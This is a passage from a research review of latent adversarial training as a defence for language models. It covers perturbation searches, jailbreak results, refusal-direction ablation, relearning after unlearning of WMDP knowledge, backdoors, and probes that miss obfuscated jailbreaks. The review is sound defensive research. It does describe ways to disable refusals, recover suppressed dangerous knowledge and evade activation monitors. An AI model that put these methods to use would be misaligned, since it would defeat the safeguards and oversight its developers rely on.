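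2. Take eight harmful prompts. For each direction, add λv to the activations of every token at layer 10, where λ sets the strength.
3. At layer 20, subtract the activations from a run without the perturbation. The difference is the shift that the perturbation caused.
4. Average each direction's shift over the eight prompts. The 64 averages, c₁ to c₆₄, become the columns of a matrix C.
5. Adjust the directions to increase the nuclear norm of C. Repeat the calculation for ten steps.

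In symbols, with V standing for the whole set of directions, the search is:

max_V ‖C(V)‖_*, subject to ‖v_k‖₂ = 1 for every k

The nuclear norm, ‖C‖_*, is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how far its columns extend in each independent direction. Suppose there are only two perturbations, each causing a shift of length 3. If both shifts point the same way, the columns are (3, 0) and (3, 0), the singular values are about 4.2 and 0, and the nuclear norm is about 4.2. If the shifts are at right angles, the columns are (3, 0) and (0, 3), both singular values are 3, and the norm is 6. The second pair scores higher although the shifts are the same length, so the search favours perturbations that have different effects.

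Averaging the shifts over prompts before taking the norm also makes the search favour perturbations that have a similar effect on many prompts. If a perturbation shifts one prompt's activations by (3, 0) and another's by (−3, 0), the average shift is zero and adds nothing to the norm.

Training then updates the weights so that the model refuses the harmful prompts under all 64 perturbations. It also applies the perturbations to harmless prompts and trains the model to keep its predictions on them close to the original model's. Sheshadri and colleagues did not perturb their harmless prompts.

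The search finds harmful answers even though its objective doesn't measure harm, because the model normally refuses and a large shift away from its usual behaviour often makes it comply. In one run, the random starting directions produced harmful answers 17% of the time. This rose to 72% after two steps and stayed above 60% for the rest of the search. Different directions led to role-play, code, other languages or plain compliance.

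Measured by the spread of the shifts at layer 20, the random directions were more varied than the final ones. The shifts covered the equivalent of 55 independent directions at the start, 22 after one step and about 42 at the end. The harmful answers, however, became more varied.

The results against seven attacks were better than those of the targeted version. The scores below are average StrongReject ratings, where lower is safer. CodeChameleon disguises the request as an encrypted coding task:

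| Model | All seven, original | All seven, targeted | All seven, target-free | CodeChameleon, original | CodeChameleon, targeted | CodeChameleon, target-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.4 | 10.2 | 4.1 | 23.3 | 19.9 | 6.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.7 | 6.6 | 4.2 | 22.3 | 19.2 | 8.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.8 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 25.9 | 22.8 | 8.9 |

Targeted training lowered the average attack success rate considerably but hardly affected CodeChameleon, the clearest example so far of a held-out attack that the method fails to stop. Both methods modestly reduced ordinary ability, with average accuracy on a set of standard benchmarks falling by 1.3 to 4.3 points after targeted training and by 0.8 to 2.6 points after the target-free version.

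Chen and colleagues credit the improvement to variety. In an experiment on Qwen, they created 512 directions and found that training on the 64 least alike worked as well as training on all of them, and that both worked better than training on a single targeted direction. But they didn't try 64 directions that were all alike, or 64 targeted at different bad answers, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from the effect of having more than one direction. A single direction is also a weaker attack than Sheshadri and colleagues' search, which finds a separate perturbation for every prompt at several layers.

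On Qwen, protection improved sharply as Chen and colleagues raised the perturbation strength, λ, from 5 to 15. Above 15, protection became slightly worse and the model refused more harmless requests. Using more directions also helped, but mostly up to 64.

The method only partly removes the need to specify the bad behaviour beforehand. Nobody has to write a bad answer, and the search can find styles of misbehaviour that the developer didn't think of. But training still used 1,000 harmful prompts with a refusal for each, so the developer had to know which requests were harmful and how the model should respond. A backdoor that adds security holes to ordinary code has no harmful prompt to start from. If the developer ran the same search on ordinary coding requests, most large changes in the model's behaviour would be harmless, and there would be no refusal to train towards. Untargeted latent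 adversarial training needs only examples of good behaviour.

Chen and colleagues describe another limit of every version of the method. Adding a vector to the activations explores only straight-line changes near the model's usual state, and real jailbreaks probably change that state in more complicated ways.

### Human attackers, larger models and deployment

In 2024, Li and colleagues reported in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* that people could jailbreak defended models, including one trained with latent adversarial training, over multiple turns of conversation. Nobody appears to have repeated this test on a newer version, and the 2026 comparisons all used automated attacks.

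They also all used small models, with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The largest was Gemma-2-9B. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* states that nobody has tested whether 66 statements would be enough for a larger model. Outside researchers could run these methods on larger open models at greater expense, but not on a company's closed models, because the search needs access to activations and gradients. No AI company appears to have said publicly that it uses latent adversarial training on a deployed model.

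| Question | Where the studies agree | What depends on the setup |
|---|---|---|
| Does it block automated attacks? | Success rates or harmfulness scores fell substantially on every model | Whether the attack resembles plain compliance; CodeChameleon mostly still worked |
| Does it damage ordinary ability? | Strong protection usually cost something | The amount, from under 2 points to a nearly useless model, even for the same model in different hands |
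| Does it cause refusals of harmless requests? | Refusals rose wherever researchers measured them | The rate, which varies with the test prompts, the stopping point and the data used to prevent it |
| Must training mention the harms? | Both personality papers reduced attacks without harmful examples | Which model, since Llama 2 gained little, and which statements, since poor choices destroyed general ability |
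| How strong must the search be? | Weaker searches gave less protection in the three papers that varied the pruning, the number of directions or the size of the perturbation | How much is enough; on Qwen2.5-7B, perturbations that were too strong gave slightly less protection and more refusals of harmless requests |
| Does a more varied search help? | Only Chen and colleagues tested this, with better results on three models | Whether variety or the number of perturbations is responsible |

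## What is inside the models after training

Latent adversarial training could lower attack success rates by changing a model in several ways. Suppose a model used to explain how to make a bomb and now refuses. Training may have removed the knowledge, or the model may still have it and refuse to share it. It may also still explain bomb-making in a few situations, with activations that a harmfulness probe no longer flags.

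If the knowledge is gone, neither a new jailbreak nor a little further training can bring it back. If the model still has the knowledge and only refuses to share it, someone who can edit its weights may be able to get past the refusal. If the remaining misbehaviour has become harder to detect, the developer should not rely on probes to catch it.

Researchers can test for removal by retraining the model on a few examples and measuring how fast the ability returns. A model that has lost an ability should need about as much training to regain it as a model that never had it would need to learn it. To test for suppression, researchers can disable the refusal and see whether harmful answers come back. To test for concealment, they need failures that survived the training and probes fitted before and after it.

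A probe that still works after training isn't a sign that training failed. A model has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in order to refuse them, so a harmfulness probe should still respond to harmful requests after good safety training. A model may also still represent a backdoor's trigger after training has stopped the trigger from causing the bad behaviour.

### Disabling the refusal

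In 2024, Arditi and colleagues showed that refusal in chat models depends largely on one direction in the residual stream. To find it, researchers record activations on harmful requests, such as one for a script that exploits software vulnerabilities, and on harmless ones, such as one for health tips. They then subtract one average from the other:

r = (average activation on harmful requests) − (average activation on harmless requests)

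If the average activation is (5, 1) on harmful requests and (1, 1) on harmless ones, then the difference r is (4, 0). This direction is removed as in concept ablation fine-tuning, but after the model has been trained. If the model then answers harmful requests, it already had the ability to answer them.

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* applied this test to three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat. One was the released model, which had ordinary safety fine-tuning. The others added an adapter trained with perturbations, either of the embeddings or of the residual stream at the fourth layer. The researchers computed each direction from 100 pairs of requests at layer 14 of 32, then removed it at every layer and token position. The table shows how often each model still refused 520 harmful requests:

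| Model | Own direction removed | Released model's direction removed | Latent-trained model's direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 20.4% | 20.4% | 10.8% |
| Embedding-space training | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
| Latent adversarial training | 16.9% | 25.8% | 16.9% |

When each model's own direction was removed, the model with embedding-space training held up best by a wide margin. The latent-trained model did only 3.5 percentage points worse than the released one. The paper calls it notably worse, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap (13.7% to 20.1%, and 16.9% to 23.9%), so the difference could easily be due to chance.

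When either of the two directions was removed from all three models, the latent-trained model refused most often. In both cases it refused only slightly more often than the embedding-space-trained model, and their confidence intervals overlap too.

Removing the direction computed from the latent-trained model reduced refusals the most in all three models. It cut the released model's refusals to 10.8%, while removing the released model's own direction cut them only to 20.4%. Latent adversarial training therefore seems to have made the model's existing refusal direction more distinct, and so easier to find and remove. It doesn't seem to have built a separate mechanism, because removing the direction would then have affected the other two models less.

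This is evidence that training suppressed the ability to comply. If training had removed that ability, disabling the refusal would have had little effect. However, a model that doesn't refuse may still fail to give a usable answer. Removing directions from layers 2 to 4 of the latent-trained model produced many invalid responses, though layer 14 was the most effective layer for all three models.

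The experiment also used Casper and colleagues' untargeted method. Targeted training makes compliance less likely under perturbation, so it could produce a different result. The experiment tested only one model. The harmful and harmless requests came from different datasets, so r may reflect differences in wording or subject as well as in harm.

### Concentrated in two directions

The researchers had expected perturbations to spread refusal over many directions, which would have made it harder to remove. To check this, they subtracted the activation on the harmless request from the activation on the harmful one for each of the 100 pairs, then applied singular value decomposition to the differences. This method finds perpendicular directions, called components, that describe the differences, and orders them by how much of the variance each explains. If every harmful request shifted the activations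 in exactly the same direction, the first component would explain all of the variance.

Latent adversarial training concentrated the differences in the top two components, which together explained about 74% of the variance, compared with 54% in the released model. The first component explained 49.4% of the variance in the released model, 43.8% after embedding-space training and about 54% after latent adversarial training. The second explained about 5% in the first two models and 20% in the latent-trained one.

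The paper suggests that this concentration makes the refusal direction a more effective target. That may be right, but about three-quarters of the increase over the released model came from the second component, and the experiment removed only one direction. Removing the second component as well would show whether it also contributes to refusal.

Plots of the activations along the two directions of greatest variation also showed less separation between harmful and harmless requests after latent adversarial training. A probe could still do as well as before, because it uses whichever direction best separates the two groups, and the activations may vary little along that direction overall.

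*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that training on refusals with more varied opening words can spread refusal over more directions and weaken this attack. Sheshadri and colleagues took their refusals from a single model, Llama 2, so more varied refusals might be an easy way to improve their method. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a separate direction for each set of prompts and treats removing it as a test of whether the direction is relevant, not as proof that refusal depends on it. A model that keeps refusing after losing one direction may be using another.

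A model can also resist the removal of its refusal directions by not relying on refusals. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, this attack raised the harmfulness score of the ordinary Llama 3 8B from 0.09 to 0.76, but changed the scores of models trained against continuously updated probes by between −0.03 and +0.07. Those models tended to give evasive or garbled answers instead of refusing, so there was little refusal behavior to remove.

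Tests of the refusal direction do not show whether the model still recognises harm. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) argues that models represent harmfulness and refusal differently. It also fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions and found that adding a refusal direction, computed after the fine-tuning, to their activations still made them refuse harmless requests. The direction's effect weakened only slightly with more training examples. Training can therefore change a model's behaviour while leaving much of the mechanism for the opposite behaviour in place.

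### Relearning after unlearning

Unlearning experiments give more direct evidence about removal, because they aim to make a model lose particular knowledge. Sheshadri and colleagues first tried to make Llama-2-7B-chat forget the Harry Potter books. They trained it towards a generic rewrite of the text and away from the original, with or without latent perturbations, then tried to extract the knowledge.

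When the prompt included a summary of the books, the model's familiarity score was 0.575 before unlearning, 0.116 after ordinary unlearning and 0.039 after unlearning with latent perturbations. Jailbreak prompts and questions in Spanish also recovered less of the knowledge when training had used the perturbations. However, the perturbations lowered the MMLU score from 45.6% to 43.9%. The unlearning tests only vary the prompt, so they can't show whether the model has lost the knowledge or learned to withhold it more consistently.

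The second experiment included retraining. Sheshadri and colleagues used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology and cybersecurity knowledge that could help someone cause harm, and tried to remove that knowledge from Zephyr-7B. They added latent perturbations, chosen to make the dangerous documents likely again, to two existing methods:

- Gradient ascent makes documents on the dangerous topics less likely, while training on other text preserves general ability.
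- Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the activations on those documents towards a random vector and leaves activations on other text alone.

Before unlearning, Zephyr-7B answered 62.5% of the biology questions correctly. This fell to 37.4% after gradient ascent and to 26.9% after gradient ascent with latent perturbations. Random guessing gives 25%, so a developer who ran only this test would conclude that the second model had lost almost all of the tested knowledge.

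Sheshadri and colleagues then took two examples from the material that the model was supposed to forget and trained on them repeatedly for up to 20 steps. They recorded the highest score at steps 5, 10 and 20:

| Model | Biology after relearning | Cybersecurity after relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, for comparison | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Gradient ascent | 63.0% | 42.2% |
| Gradient ascent with latent perturbations | 55.4% | 40.0% |
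| RMU | 50.3% | 35.0% |
| RMU with latent perturbations | 43.0% | 31.0% |

The model trained with gradient ascent alone regained all of its lost biology score, while the one trained with latent perturbations added regained about 80% of its loss, rising from 26.9% to 55.4%. Two examples are very unlikely to contain the answers to hundreds of questions, so most of that knowledge must still have been in the weights. If training had removed it, the score should have stayed near 25%.

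Averaged over both methods and both subjects, retraining restored 74.7% of the lost performance in models trained without latent perturbations and 59.9% in models trained with them. The perturbations helped, but 20 steps of retraining on two examples still restored more than half of the lost performance, so most of the knowledge had not been removed.

The percentages also somewhat understate how quickly the models trained with latent perturbations relearned. Those models had usually forgotten more, so the same gain was a smaller share of the points they had lost. On the cybersecurity questions, for example, RMU models gained 6.6 points whether or not they had trained with latent perturbations, which was about 45% of the points lost without perturbations and 35% with them. On the biology test after gradient ascent, the model trained with latent perturbations gained more points than the one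 trained without them, 28.5 compared with 25.6.

The final scores are more useful for judging the defence. Models trained with latent perturbations scored lower after relearning in all four comparisons, so an attacker would get less from the same amount of retraining. With three runs per method, some of these differences are uncertain. For RMU on biology, the standard errors were 5.8 and 7.4 points, about as large as the difference between the scores.

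Sheshadri and colleagues say that their results overall "support but do not yet confirm" the hypothesis that latent adversarial training removes the circuitry behind bad behaviour. Even "support" seems too strong for the unlearning experiments if removal means that the knowledge is gone, since they show better suppression and perhaps some removal.

Researchers could make the relearning test more precise by adding a control: a model that never saw the dangerous biology, trained on the same two examples. If its score stayed near 25%, almost all of the recovery in the other models would come from knowledge they had kept. If its score rose too, some of the recovery would come from the examples themselves or from learning how to answer the questions.

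The same test could be applied to backdoors. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't measure how quickly their weakened backdoors came back. Fine-tuning on a few examples containing the trigger might restore a weakened backdoor much faster than it would plant the same backdoor in a clean model. In that case, latent adversarial training would have disconnected the backdoor without erasing it, and later fine-tuning might accidentally reconnect it.

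### Jailbreaks that probes miss

*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano et al., 2024) found that harmfulness probes can classify successful jailbreaks as benign in models defended with latent adversarial training or circuit breakers, even when the probes were fitted to those models. A developer who combines latent adversarial training with a probe may therefore get less protection from the probe than its accuracy on the original model suggests.

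Selection could produce the same result even if the training did not teach the model to hide harmful content. Suppose 100 jailbreaks work on a model and a probe detects 90 of them. Training then blocks 88 of those 90, because the model also classifies them as harmful, but only 2 of the 10 that the probe misses. Ten jailbreaks still work, and the probe misses eight of them.

In this invented example, the share of successful jailbreaks that the probe detects falls from 90% to 20%, although the training hasn't moved or hidden anything. The model is much safer, with 10 working jailbreaks instead of 100. But the number that also get past the probe only drops from 10 to 8, so the two defences largely protect against the same attacks.

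Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training change models in different ways, yet both left jailbreaks that probes missed. Selection seems at least as likely an explanation as concealment, because any defence that relies on the model recognising harm may tend to leave the attacks in which the model doesn't recognise it. But the result doesn't rule out that both methods changed how the models represent harm.

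Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by testing probes on jailbreaks that work on the model both before and after training. If a probe fitted to the original model missed these jailbreaks before training, selection explains why they look benign afterwards. If that probe detected them before training, but neither it nor a new probe detects them afterwards, the training has probably changed how the model represents harm.

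In the conference version of the same paper, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026) report that some probe designs are more robust than others, so one probe's failure doesn't mean that every probe would fail. They also report that evading monitors made a model worse at writing database code, so misbehaviour that requires difficult work may be harder to hide than a simple harmful answer.

### Old and new probes on the same failures

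Nobody appears to have published the experiment that would settle whether latent adversarial training itself makes misbehaviour harder to detect. It needs a probe fitted to the original model, another of the same kind fitted after training, and a set of failures that occur both before and after. The original probe must detect those failures in the original model, or there is no loss of detection to measure. The results on the trained model would then have different meanings:

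| Original probe | New probe | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Detects the failures | Detects the failures | The training hasn't hidden them from these probes |
| Misses the failures | Detects the failures | Their representation has moved, and refitting the probe is enough |
| Misses the failures | Misses the failures | Probes of this kind can no longer read them as harmful |
| Detects the failures | Misses the failures | The new probe's training data or fitting is at fault |

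If both probes miss the failures, researchers should fit another probe on some of the failures and test it on the rest. If that probe works, the information is still in the model but is represented differently than it is for ordinary harmful content. This result would be only partly reassuring, because a developer who had never seen those failures would still miss them.

Any fine-tuning normally shifts a model's internal representations somewhat. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) took harmfulness probes trained on base models and tested them on distilled reasoning models and instruction-tuned chat models derived from them. The harmfulness direction had rotated by up to 35 degrees, but the probes kept similar accuracy. The cosine of 35 degrees is about 0.82, so most of the signal still lies along the old direction.

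The experiment therefore needs comparison models, one with the same refusal training but no perturbation and another with embedding-space training. If the old probe loses the same amount of accuracy on all the models, latent perturbations aren't the cause.

Testing a probe on a different version of the model is routine. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) fitted harmful-behaviour probes to fine-tuned models and tested each probe on the others. All 30 pairings beat chance. When a probe was fitted and tested on the same model, its AUROC ranged from about 0.75 to 0.95, depending on the model and layer. Researchers would therefore need to know how well a probe worked originally before attributing a low score to the training.

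AUROC should not be the only measure, because a probe can have a good AUROC and still catch few failures at the low false-alarm rate a deployed system would need. In the study of rotated probes, a threshold set on one dataset did not transfer to another, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Latent-trained models often refuse such prompts, so the test should include them to check that the probe detects harm and not just alarming words.

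Finding enough failures may be the hardest part. If an attack works on 3% of requests, 1,000 requests give only about 30 failures. The model also has to write the harmful answers itself, because it may represent its own misbehaviour differently from harmful text it reads from another model.

Backdoors avoid some of these problems, since the same trigger works before and after training and researchers can put it in as many prompts as they like. The ILoveAppleJuice backdoor would be a good candidate, because it still lowered the model's safety score by 3.9 points after latent adversarial training. Researchers could fit a probe to harmful and harmless answers to prompts without the trigger, then run it on the harmful answers that the trigger still produces. Sheshadri and colleagues have published their code and trained models, which should make the work easier.

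*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* comes closest to this experiment. It fitted linear probes before and after training against probes, and found that their accuracy was similar. But those probes were fitted to labelled examples of harmful text, and the comparison didn't focus on failures that had survived the training. An exact repeat with latent adversarial training wouldn't focus on those failures either.

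The experiment would be most informative on a task that rewards misbehaviour. If both probes still detected the surviving failures there, that would be good evidence against hiding, and much stronger evidence than the same result on a task that gives the model no reason to misbehave.
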